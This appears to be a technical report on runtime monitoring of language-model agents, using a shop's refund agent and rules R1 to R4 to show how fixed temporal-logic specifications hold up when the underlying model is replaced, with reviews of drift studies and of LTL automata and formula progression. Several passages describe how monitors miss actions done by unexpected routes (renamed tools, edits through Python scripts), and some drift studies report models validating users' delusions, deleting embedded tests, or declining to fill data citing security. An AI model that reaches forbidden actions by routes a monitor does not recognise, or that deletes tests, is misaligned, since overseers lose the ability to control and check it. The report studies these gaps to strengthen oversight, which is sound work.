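# Runtime monitoring of AI agents against fixed specifications when the underlying model is replaced

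## What is being monitored, and what stays fixed when the model changes?

Runtime monitoring means checking what a program does, as it runs, against rules written beforehand. Engineers have long used it on safety-critical systems and on business processes such as invoicing. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are language models that can act as well as talk. A customer-service agent, for example, may pay out refunds. A company can leave its rules for such an agent unchanged for years, but it can't keep the same language model that long, because providers retire old models, often within a year or two of release, and sometimes swap one for another without changing the name. So it matters whether the same rules still keep the agent within bounds after the model changes.

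### The agent and its trace

A language model on its own only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by giving it tools and putting it in a loop. The model writes a tool call, a structured request such as "refund $60 on order 1182". Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as new input, and the loop repeats until the task ends. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) note that an agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through these calls, and they place their monitor between the agent and its tools.

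A monitor for a customer service agent needs to cover messages as well as tool calls, because a message can do harm without any call. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) cites the 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for false statements by its chatbot.

The trace is the ordered record of all these events. A short trace might contain a customer's request for $60 back on order 1182, a call asking a supervisor to approve the refund, the supervisor's approval, the refund call, the payment system's receipt and an e-mail confirming the refund. A monitor uses only this record, which does not include the model's weights or the computation that led the model to propose the refund.

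### Four rules for a refund agent

Suppose a shop runs such an agent and wants it to keep to four rules:

- **R1.** No refund on an order before someone has approved a refund for that order.
- **R2.** Refunds to one customer total at most $200 a day.
- **R3.** Every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation to the customer.
- **R4.** The agent never misstates the refund policy.

Together the four rules make up the specification, a precise statement of which traces are acceptable. So that a program can check such rules, most researchers write them in temporal logic, which adds a few words about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not".

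"Always" means at every point in the trace. R2 requires that today's refunds to this customer always total $200 or less. "Eventually" means now or at some later point. R3 uses both terms, requiring that it always be true that if the agent issues a refund, it eventually sends a confirmation. R3 has no deadline. Alamdari and colleagues make the same point about a rule that every valid invoice must eventually be paid, which a company obeys whether it pays at once or months later. If the shop wants confirmations within the hour, it has to write that deadline into the rule.

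"Until" means that one thing holds up to the moment when another becomes true. R1 fits this form fairly well, as "no refund on order 1182 until an approval for order 1182". It can also be written with "once in the past", as "always, if the agent refunds an order, then an approval for that order has occurred once in the past". The second version is closer to what the shop means, because the standard form of "until" also requires the second thing to happen at some point. An order that nobody ever approves or refunds would therefore violate the first version but not the second.

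R1 may still not express everything the shop intends. As written, it lets a single approval cover two refunds on the same order. A monitor will enforce that reading whether the agent runs on the old model or the new one.

R4's logic is trivial, since it needs only "always" and "not". The only hard part is deciding whether a sentence misstates the policy.

### Which parts does an upgrade replace?

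A model upgrade, meaning the replacement of the language model inside the agent, touches only some of what the shop has deployed.

| Part | In the refund agent | Does a model upgrade replace it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Chooses each message and tool call | Yes |
| Prompt | The shop's standing instructions to the model, with the text of its refund policy | No, though the shop may rewrite it to suit the new model |
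| Tools | The functions for approvals, refunds and e-mail | Usually not |
| Labeller | Decides which statements are true at each event, such as "this is a refund" or "this message misstates the policy" | Not if it is ordinary code; a labeller that is itself a model has upgrades of its own |
| Specification | R1 to R4 | No |
| Monitor | Keeps track of approvals and totals, and reports whether each rule is violated, satisfied or still undecided | No |

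The bottom two rows can stay fixed when the model changes because the definition of the property to be checked does not refer to the model. Alamdari and colleagues describe the model as a black box M, a function that takes the history of inputs and outputs so far, *h*, and returns the next output, M(*h*). They define the property as a separate function that maps sequences of inputs and outputs to a verdict. Replacing the model will probably change the sequences, but it will not change the verdict on any given sequence.

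That argument assumes that the labeller's yes-or-no statements are correct. The rules are built from these statements, called predicates, and research groups differ on what should decide them. In the system of Xiao and colleagues, every predicate is a fixed test that code can run: whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, how many calls it has made so far. Alamdari and colleagues use a language model for the labelling and formal methods only for the reasoning about time. Code is enough for R1 to R3, provided that refunds, approvals and confirmations all pass through known tools. It is poorly suited to R4, because an agent can misdescribe a refund policy in too many ways to list. A labelling model can handle that variety, but it also makes mistakes, which may depend on how the agent phrases things. If the shop uses the same model for the agent and the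 labeller, one upgrade replaces both.

R2 raises a bookkeeping problem. Xiao and colleagues keep running totals in a separate counter for each session, which is roughly one conversation, but a customer can open five conversations in a day. The monitor therefore has to start each session's counter at the amount the customer has already received. Upgrading the model does not affect this step.

Tools usually stay the same when the model is replaced, but they can change. In September 2026 Google replaced its ready-made Antigravity agent with a new version whose built-in tools had different names and arguments. The tool for creating files went from `write_file` to `write_to_file`, and edits moved to another tool. Consider a rule that the agent must never call `write_file` on a protected folder. After the switch, no event would match the unchanged rule, so the monitor would report no violations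 even if the agent overwrote files there. A shop that owns its refund tool can avoid this by keeping the tool's name and format the same.

### How models get replaced

In the simplest kind of upgrade, the operator (here, the shop) chooses a newer model, tests it, and changes the model ID in one line of configuration. Providers differ in what they guarantee about the model behind an ID.

Many IDs refer to a snapshot, a frozen copy of a model. Older ones often include a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company dropped the date with its 4.6 generation, but an ID such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` still refers to one fixed set of weights, and an updated model gets a new ID. With some other names, the model behind the name can change. For models before the 4.6 generation, Anthropic also accepted short aliases that led to the most recent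 dated snapshot. Google offers names ending in "latest" and promises two weeks' notice by e-mail before it changes the model behind one. OpenAI's *Changelog* records new models behind the name `chat-latest` on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, each time with a recommendation to use other models in production.

Providers also retire snapshots. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It gave notice for the September 29, 2025 snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026 and retired it on November 30, fourteen months after the snapshot date. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, barring safety or compliance concerns, and as little as two weeks for previews. It is due to shut down the original GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025 on December 11, 2026. Pinning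 a snapshot therefore lets the operator choose the day of the upgrade within a window of some months, but not skip the upgrade without a special arrangement with the provider.

If an operator misses the deadline at Anthropic, requests to the retired model fail with an error. The refund agent stops, customers complain, and somebody notices. Google has instead redirected requests for several of its models to other models. In July 2026, its documentation said stable models "usually don't change" and gave `gemini-3.5-flash` as the example of a stable name. Since October 8, Google has automatically sent requests for that name to Gemini 3.6 Flash. On the same day, it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An agent built on either one keeps working, but it runs on a different model even though the operator's code hasn't changed. This is better for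 the shop's sales than an error, but worse for anyone relying on tests of the old model, because no error alerts them that the tests are out of date.

Platforms that sit between the provider and the business can also replace the model. Retell AI, a platform on which other businesses build their agents, announced in *05 25 model replacements* (2026) that on May 25, 2026, it would automatically move customers off several models, including from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. A shop on such a platform may not deal directly with the model's provider and may never receive the provider's emails.

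An agent's behaviour can also change slightly while the model's weights stay the same. Anthropic warns that the software around a model, including the safety classifiers and the code that picks each next word, can change over time and produce minor differences under the same model ID. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed a bug that had been degrading their understanding of images. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A refund agent that judges photographs of damaged goods would have behaved slightly differently after the fix, under the same model name. These examples don't show how much behaviour typically shifts, which has to be measured, but they mean that an unchanged model ID is weak evidence of an unchanged agent.

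### Monitoring, testing and proof

The standard advice for an upgrade is to test the new model first. OpenAI tells customers to run representative requests through both the old and new models and compare the results before switching. These tests can reveal that the new model is ruder or slower, or that it skips confirmations. But the results apply only to the model tested, and they provide little evidence about situations that nobody thought to include.

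Proof in advance would be much stronger than runtime monitoring. For some software, engineers can prove mathematically that no possible run breaks a given rule. This is far harder when a language model chooses the actions, because its choices are partly random and nobody has a compact description of what it might do next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents, and concluded that no system yet gives formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks.

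Runtime monitoring checks only the current run, one event at a time, without trying to predict what the model will do in general. The shop therefore learns nothing from it about tomorrow's conversations. But because the monitor needs no theory of the model, there is reason to hope it can be carried over from one model to the next.

Whether the monitor reports violations or blocks them is a separate decision. If it only reports them, an agent can refund $60 without approval and the money is gone, but a person finds out and can act. If it blocks them, it holds each proposed action and stops any that would break a rule, so the unapproved $60 never leaves the account. Xiao and colleagues use the same written rules in both ways, to block actions during a run and to score recorded traces afterwards. Alamdari and colleagues add a component that estimates the risk of a future violation, and another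 that changes the agent's input or replaces its output before the violation occurs. These risk estimates depend on what a particular model is likely to do next, so they are more vulnerable to a model upgrade than a check of what the agent has just proposed.

A gate can also use only the information available when it runs. It can check the amount of a proposed refund before the payment goes out, but not whether the payment will succeed. When R3 is violated, the gate has no action to block, because the violation is a missing confirmation.

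For each thing a monitor is supposed to secure, we need to ask whether the guarantee holds for any model or only for the model on which it was measured. Suppose that every refund must pass through the gate, and that the labeller is a few lines of code that correctly recognise refunds and approvals. Then no refund goes out without an approval, whichever current or future model the shop uses. Now suppose that a labelling model caught 95 of 100 misstatements of the policy in a trial. One agent's model wrote those misstatements, and a newer model may get the policy wrong in subtler ways. The share of customers whose problem the agent solves without triggering a rule was also measured with only one model.

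## How much does behaviour change when one model version replaces another?

A labeller's trial score, or a count of solved customer problems, applies to a new model only if the new model behaves much like the old one. Researchers use the term "behaviour drift" for a change in what a system does on the same inputs between two dates or two model versions. They have measured it since 2023, mostly by asking two versions the same questions and comparing single answers. Comparisons of what whole agents do are much newer and rarer.

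### GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

The best-known measurement is still from Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers, half prime and half composite, was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about chance level. The prompt told the model to think step by step. The March version did so, averaging 638 characters per answer, while the June version mostly answered just yes or no. Over the same months, the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

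An earlier version of the paper had used only primes, which made the drop look much larger. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported it as a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the main criticism in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version was checking for divisors, so the March version scored well on a test made only of primes and the June version scored badly. They argued that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence its capability had fallen.

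The 84% on the balanced test doesn't quite fit that account, since a model that always guesses "prime" would score 50%. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about 95% of composites have such a factor. The March version could identify 16,450 as even, so it seems to have had some skill on easy cases that the June version did not show when given the same prompt.

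The criticism does not affect the findings about format, which matter more to anyone running an agent. Chen and colleagues gave 50 easy programming problems to GPT-4 and asked for code only. The share of answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version, because the June version put display formatting around its code. With the formatting removed, 70% of the June answers passed, against 52% in March. A program that ran the answers directly would therefore have broken even though the code had improved.

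They found the reverse with a small agent that looked up facts in Wikipedia. The March version answered 1.2% of questions correctly and the June version 37.8%, partly because the March version often failed to write its actions in the format the surrounding software required. The software then returned an error even when the model had found the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this kind of drift breaks products, whether or not the model's capability has changed.

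### How much does a model differ from itself?

A model's choices are partly random, so one version may answer the same question differently when asked twice, and any comparison of two versions includes this noise. Chen and colleagues measured it for GPT-3.5 on questions from opinion polls. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers changed. As a baseline, they also ran each version twice, and the answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

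Suppose the shop has 200 recorded customer requests and notes, for each one, whether the agent asks a supervisor for approval. It runs the old model twice, and the decisions differ on 14 requests, or 7%. It then runs the new model, whose decisions differ from the old model's on 54 requests, or 27%. The excess over the baseline is 20 percentage points. Treating the two comparisons as independent, its standard error is

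√(0.07 × 0.93 / 200 + 0.27 × 0.73 / 200) ≈ 0.036,

or 3.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 27 points. The new model has clearly drifted.

Now suppose that the new model differs on only 18 of the 200 requests. That is 9%, or 2 points above the baseline, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +7 points, so an unchanged model could easily have produced the same result.

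*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests for changes in a model's stable tendencies, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or accepts being shut down. To check the method, Kaplan had every model answer every question twice and compared the two sets of answers. The true difference was zero because the same model answered both times. On questions about self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 model configurations, the number expected by chance.

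Kaplan also reports that the smallest drift a test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. To detect the shop's 2-point excess that reliably, a test would need about 2,900 requests instead of 200. In Kaplan's own test, which used 30 questions in six phrasings each, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the desired answer and 6.5 to 11 points for less consistent models. Readings of one unmodified model also varied by up to 3 points between servers, so rerunning the old model alongside the new one is safer than relying on last year's results.

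Changes in rare behaviour are even harder to detect, and most of what a monitor is meant to catch is rare. If the old model skips the approval step in 1 of 200 requests and the new one skips it in 3 of 200, the rate may have tripled, but a test of this size can't distinguish that from chance.

Kaplan deliberately produced drift by training two small open models on bad medical advice, so the results don't show how much a provider's upgrade changes a model's behaviour. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, the model that could reason before answering shifted by 1.2 points on the self-interest questions with reasoning on, and by 30 points with it off. So if an operator upgrades a model and also turns down its reasoning to save money, a test at the old reasoning setting could miss the effect of the second change.

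### Two tests of an unchanged name

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which Kaplan cites, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested the model behind the name `gpt-5-chat-latest` in August and October 2025. Another model played a user sliding into delusion or conspiracy theories over 20 turns, starting from 14 different prompts. In August, harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, outweighed helpful behaviour, such as pushing back, by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar ratio.

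The August conversations came from an earlier project, so a difference in set-up might have caused the reversal. That is less likely because results for `chatgpt-4o-latest` stayed roughly the same between the two dates. Fourteen conversations are few, and the name is one that can be switched to a new model. The result suggests how far behaviour can change under one name, but it is not good evidence of how much it typically changes.

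*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports something similar even for a dated snapshot, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. The main measure averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers infer that OpenAI silently changed the model. That is possible, but a fault in their own software could also produce eight exact zeros, and this is a single case.

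### Changes behind a better average

A newer model usually scores higher overall, but the average is a poor predictor of how it handles individual requests. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave two pairs of small open models 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions, asking each question ten times. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with the newer model doing reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, and performance changed on at least a fifth of the questions.

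Cacioli counts a change on a question as reliable if the model gives at least two more or two fewer correct answers out of ten. That threshold is rather low, because an unchanged model that gets a question right half the time would show a gap that large about half the time. But among the changed questions, the median shift was five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen, which is hard to explain as noise.

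Cacioli also found that an ordinary test of the Llama pair, with one answer per question from each version, would have missed 179 of the 425 reliably changed questions. It would have shown a change on 329 questions, 83 of which had not reliably changed.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements, twenty each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task and left out the other ten. The researchers then compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. In 22.9% of cases, a newer version met a requirement less often than the older one. Very small drops counted, so noise probably accounts for some of these cases.

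After an update, compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of the requirements left out of the prompt, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that a reader could skim. Models often do what a developer wants without being told, and the developer has no reason to notice until a new version stops doing it.

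The same could happen to confirmations at the shop. If the old model always sent them, the prompt may never mention them, and R3 would be the only written record of the requirement. Putting every requirement into the prompt wouldn't fully solve this, because Yang and colleagues found that models follow long lists less well, with drops of up to 19%.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) compared output format and refusals across seven Claude models, running 25 prompts by hand three to five times each. Functions for passwords and databases stayed mostly stable, but output in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, varied. Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in an extra layer of data, and Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 changed the type of error their code raised. Given a prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 filled in the JSON, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned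 it empty, citing security.

The researchers used the chat website and report no rates, so their results show that such changes happen but not how often. They also saw a database function from Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next, and suspected an unannounced change by the provider. With so few runs, ordinary randomness would explain the difference equally well.

A behaviour can also disappear in one version and return in a later one. According to *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Haiku 3 preserved all the small tests embedded in the Python code it worked on, Haiku 3.5 deleted every one, and Haiku 4.5 preserved them all again. An operator who went straight from Haiku 3 to Haiku 4.5 would have seen no change in this behaviour. With Rust code, three successive versions of Claude Opus dropped the tests before Opus 4.6 kept all 28.

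If operators could predict which requests a new model would get wrong, they could send just those to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether warning signals could predict negative flips, which are questions that the old model answered correctly and the new one didn't. They used six updates of small open models and six benchmarks, and scored each signal by how often it ranked a random flip as riskier than a random non-flip, so guessing scores 0.5.

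On multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence was the best warning. On one large benchmark, this signal scored 0.82 to 0.85 when the test included only questions that the old model was known to have answered correctly. It scored 0.59 to 0.63 over all questions, which is closer to an operator's position. On harder mathematics and on code, it often helped to also compare the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text. No signal was best across all tasks or all updates.

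Computing these signals also requires probabilities or other internal data that providers of closed models often withhold, and some signals require the old model to still be running. They are not yet a usable warning system for a company whose provider is about to retire the commercial model it uses.

Models that label text also change their judgements between versions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers six families of models that judge whether a document answers a search. It reports substantial churn in every family, and in nearly all of them, one of the two prompts tested led to far more regressions than the other. A shop that uses a model to check R4 should expect upgrading that model to change some verdicts on the same messages.

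### Changes in what agents do

Most of this evidence concerns single answers. In a series of tool calls, a small difference early on can change the agent's later steps. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how much such agents vary between runs of the same model version. Six models each carried out 19 tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, ten times. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Anyone who checked final messages for exact matches would therefore find "drift" in nearly every conversation, even with the same model.

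Runs that used the same tools in the same order were also more often correct, while differences in arguments did not predict failure. Yagubyan calls the argument differences benign, since many were just different spellings or search terms. That is reasonable for looking up a contact, but it would be a poor assumption for refunds, where the argument is the amount of money.

The best evidence on successive versions is *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026). They ran coding agents on 110 programming tasks, five times per task, with the same surrounding software for each version. The table below shows a selection of their figures. The second row counts reads that used `sed -n`, a command that prints chosen lines of a file, and the third counts edits that the agent made by writing a short Python script.

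| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions per task | 47.2 | 42.8 | 33.2 | 47.6 | 24.4 | 24.2 | 12.8 |
| Reads using `sed -n` | 6.9% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 57.7% | 53.6% | 87.4% | 76.4% |
| Edits through Python scripts | 0.3% | 4.6% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 55.1% | 69.0% | 72.1% |

Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 took almost the same number of actions but read files quite differently, so an operator who monitored only the number of actions would have missed the change. GPT-5.6 Sol took about half as many actions as GPT-5.5. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning setting from medium to its highest level increased its actions per task from 24.2 to 43.4, a bigger shift than any version change in the table.

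Badertdinov and Golubev also compared each agent with itself, by splitting its repeated runs into two halves and checking six measures of how it worked. The halves differed on three or more measures in only 0.78% of splits. By contrast, the agents differed on three or more measures in 96.7% of 60 pairs that had different models but the same surrounding software and nearly equal success rates. This shows that models with similar success rates can work in clearly different ways. The pairs were not limited to successive versions, however, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of an upgrade.

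*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a second example, from 18 simulated workplaces in which an agent can save what it learns and look it up later. On average, the agent running GPT-5.4 correctly saved 48% of the facts on the researchers' checklist about how each workplace was organised, and 33% of those about its rules. With GPT-5.5 in the same surrounding software, the figures were 60% and 54%. The newer model also scored 66 out of 100 on the tasks when it could use its saved notes, against 15 for the older one, so part of the apparent drift is an improvement in competence.

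Few comparisons of this kind have been published. Neither of the two discussed here was designed to count broken rules, and neither tested an agent that handles real customers' money. No one has yet measured how often an upgrade makes a refund agent skip an approval.

### Which changes reach the tool calls?

How a change affects the shop's monitor depends on whether it shows up in the tool calls or only in the wording of messages. A new tone can affect the verdict on R4 but not those on R1 to R3.

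| What changes with the version | Evidence | Where it shows | Rules it can affect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length, layout or tone of a message | Yang and colleagues; Kirgis and colleagues | Wording only | R4 |
| Number and order of calls | Badertdinov and Golubev | Tool calls | R1, R3 |
| Method used for the same job | Badertdinov and Golubev | Tool calls, perhaps under another tool's name | Any rule that names a tool |
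| A step that the prompt never asked for | Yang and colleagues, for text only | A missing call, if the step needs a tool | R3 |
| Format of the output | Chen and colleagues; Chishti and colleagues | Tool calls, if software has to extract them from text; otherwise wording | R3, when the confirmation call fails |

A change in how the agent refuses requests can affect its wording or its actions. If the new model declines the same request more curtly, only the wording has changed. If it declines a refund that the old model would have paid, a call has disappeared from the trace. The customer doesn't get the money, but no rule is violated, because none of the four requires the agent to pay anyone.

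Most changes in the tool calls leave the monitor's verdicts correct. If a new model tries to issue refunds before approval more often, it violates R1 more often, and a gate blocks more of its attempts. A change of method is more dangerous because the monitor may not recognise the action. A labeller that recognises edits only by the name of an editing tool would have missed 55% of GPT-5.4's edits and would miss the 72% that GPT-5.6 Sol made through Python scripts. The refund agent is less exposed to this risk as long as the payment tool is the only way to move money. If the agent can also run scripts that reach the payment system, a new model may start using them.

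## How is a written rule turned into a running monitor?

The labeller has to handle whatever a new model does, including edits made through unexpected scripts. The rest of the monitor receives only the labeller's yes-or-no statements, and engineers knew how to build that part long before language-model agents existed. Someone writes the rule as a sentence, picks the predicates it needs and combines them into a formula. A program then turns the formula into a monitor, which returns a verdict after each event.

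### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose for now that the shop has a single order, number 1182. R1, which forbids a refund before an approval, then needs only two predicates. The predicate *refund* is true when the agent calls the refund tool, and *approve* is true when a supervisor's approval arrives. The labeller turns each event into the set of predicates true of it, so an order lookup becomes the empty set and a refund becomes {refund}.

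Someone also has to decide what counts as one step. Xiao and colleagues count only the agent's own actions, and add each tool's result to the record of the call that produced it. So for them, "next" means the agent's next action, even if tool results or customer messages arrive first.

The usual language for the formula is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It describes infinite traces, whose events have the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. If φ and ψ stand for any two formulas, the basic forms have these meanings:

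- A predicate such as *refund* holds at event *i* if the labeller marked it true there.
- ¬φ ("not φ") and φ ∨ ψ ("φ or ψ") have their ordinary meanings.
- X φ ("next φ") holds at event *i* if φ holds at event *i* + 1.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds at event *i* if ψ holds at *i* or at some later event *k*, and φ holds at every event from *i* up to but not including *k*.

The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually φ", written F φ, is short for "true U φ". "Always φ", written G φ, is short for ¬F ¬φ, which means that φ is never false. "If φ then ψ", written φ → ψ, is short for ¬φ ∨ ψ.

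Since the ordinary "until" would force an approval to arrive eventually, R1 needs a weaker version, φ W ψ, which also holds if φ simply stays true forever:

¬refund W approve

A customer's session ends, so many researchers use LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces. The grammar is the same, but "eventually" means at the last event or earlier, and "always" means at every event through the last. The last event has no next event, so X φ ("next φ") is false there for any φ. At that point, "it is not true that the next event is a refund" is true, but "the next event is something other than a refund" is false. In ordinary LTL, the two statements are equivalent.

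### Why an unfinished trace needs three verdicts

While a session is running, the monitor has only the beginning of the trace. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) defines the verdict at that point by considering every way the trace could continue. The rule is violated if no continuation would satisfy it, satisfied if every continuation would, and undecided otherwise.

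They argue that a monitor with only two verdicts, "satisfied" and "violated", would be misleading. Suppose the agent has looked up order 1182 and done nothing else. "Violated" would be a false alarm, and "satisfied" would be premature because the next event could be an unapproved refund. Such a monitor can't distinguish a rule that hasn't been broken yet from one that can no longer be broken. The distinction is useful because the shop can stop monitoring R1 for an order once the verdict is "satisfied".

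The definition also implies that the monitor should raise the alarm at the first event after which no continuation could satisfy the rule.

R3, which requires a confirmation after every refund, stays undecided for as long as the session runs, because a missing confirmation might still come and a new refund might still go unconfirmed. Xiao and colleagues make this verdict more informative by splitting "undecided" in two, according to whether the rule would hold if the session stopped at that moment. After a refund with no confirmation, R3 is currently violated, but not permanently. When the session ends, the current verdict becomes final.

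### R1 as a small automaton

An automaton is a fixed set of states with a table that gives the next state for each kind of event. R1 needs three states. The monitor starts in "waiting".

| Current state | Verdict | Next state after a refund | Next state after an approval | Next state after any other event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting | Undecided | Broken | Approved | Waiting |
| Approved | Satisfied | Approved | Approved | Approved |
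| Broken | Violated | Broken | Broken | Broken |

A person can write this table by hand, but longer formulas need a general method. In Bauer and colleagues' method, a program builds two automata, one that accepts exactly the infinite traces that satisfy the formula and one that accepts exactly those that violate it. The program ignores any state from which the automaton can no longer accept a trace. Both automata then process the same events. The rule is violated if the automaton for satisfying traces can't continue, and satisfied if the automaton for violating traces can't. While both can continue, the verdict is undecided. Finally, the program combines the two automata into one machine with a single next state for each event, and merges states that behave alike.

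In their worked example, which has the same form as R1, a C++ program must not start a new thread (a parallel strand of work) until it has finished initialising. Combining the two automata gives four states, which merge into three. The resulting table is the one above, with "starts a thread" in place of the refund and "finishes initialising" in place of the approval.

That example uses the ordinary "until" and R1 uses the weaker one, but their monitors are identical. The two formulas disagree only about a trace in which neither event ever happens, which can't be known while the trace is unfinished. The verdicts can differ once the session closes, because under LTLf a session that contains only a lookup satisfies the weak version and violates the ordinary one.

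### R1 by rewriting the formula

Formula progression, the method that Alamdari and colleagues use, needs no automaton. After each event, the monitor rewrites the formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. Predicates become true or false according to the current event, and X φ becomes φ. If φ′ and ψ′ are the results of rewriting φ and ψ, the remaining temporal operators follow these rules:

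- G φ becomes φ′ ∧ G φ, where ∧ means "and".
- F φ becomes φ′ ∨ F φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)), and W follows the same pattern.

φ U ψ is satisfied if ψ holds now. Otherwise, φ must hold now and φ U ψ must hold for the rest of the trace.

In one example session, the agent looks up the order, proposes a refund without approval, obtains an approval and then proposes the refund again. The lookup makes both predicates false, so R1 becomes false ∨ (true ∧ R1), which simplifies to R1. The unapproved refund gives false ∨ (false ∧ R1), which simplifies to false. What happens next depends on whether the monitor only reports violations or also blocks them.

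| Event | Formula left, if the monitor only reports | Verdict | Formula left, if a gate blocks violations | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup | R1 | Undecided | R1 | Undecided |
| Proposed refund, no approval | false | Violated | R1, after the gate blocks the refund | Undecided |
| Approval | false | Violated | true | Satisfied |
| Second refund | false | Violated | true | Satisfied |

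If the monitor only reports, the later approval can't undo the violation. A gate first rewrites a copy of the formula. If the copy becomes false, the gate blocks the refund and keeps the previous formula. It must also leave the blocked proposal out of the trace it checks. Otherwise the formula would stay false, and the gate would block the second refund even though a supervisor had approved it.

The only formulas in this table are R1, true and false, which correspond to the automaton's three states. The two methods can differ on other rules. Suppose the shop mistakenly requires both that a refund eventually happens and that no refund ever happens. No trace can satisfy both, so the monitor of Bauer and colleagues reports a violation before the first event. Simple progression leaves the pair unchanged after every lookup and reports nothing until the agent issues a refund. Alamdari and colleagues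 prove that their progression algorithm is sound under certain conditions, which means that its verdicts are correct, but they may still come later than necessary.

### Why long traces need not slow the monitor down

The automaton stores its current state and looks up one table entry for each event. It never rereads the trace, so the work per event does not grow as the trace gets longer. Progression can produce longer formulas, but a given LTL formula leads to only finitely many that differ in meaning. Their length stays bounded if the program simplifies them well.

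Building the automaton takes the most computation. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length *n* of the formula, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Real rules rarely produce automata that large. When Bauer and colleagues built monitors from a well-known collection of practical specifications, almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total. The shop also builds the automaton only once per rule and can keep using it after a model upgrade.

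A language model that judges compliance from the transcript has more to read as the session goes on. In controlled experiments, Alamdari and colleagues found that models reasoned less accurately about the order of events when the relevant events were further apart, and when there were more rules or predicates to track.

### When approval of one order pays for another

Suppose a supervisor approves a refund on order 1182 and the agent then refunds order 1183. The approval moves the automaton into its "approved" state, where it stays, so the refund on order 1183 goes through with the verdict "satisfied". The monitor has worked correctly, but the formula cannot include an order number because *approve* is only true or false in a propositional logic such as LTL.

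The shop could define separate predicates for each order, but it would have to know every order number in advance. Xiao and colleagues allow a predicate to compare an argument with a value stored earlier in the session, such as the number of the approved order. One stored value is enough when only one order is approved at a time, but an agent handling several approved orders needs a monitor that can store a set of order numbers.

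Metric first-order temporal logic, or MFOTL, is designed for this. "First-order" means that predicates can take arguments and that formulas can refer to "every order" or "some order". "Metric" means that every event has a timestamp and that temporal operators can have time limits. If ONCE means "now or at some earlier event", R1 becomes:

G ∀o (refund(o) → ONCE approve(o))

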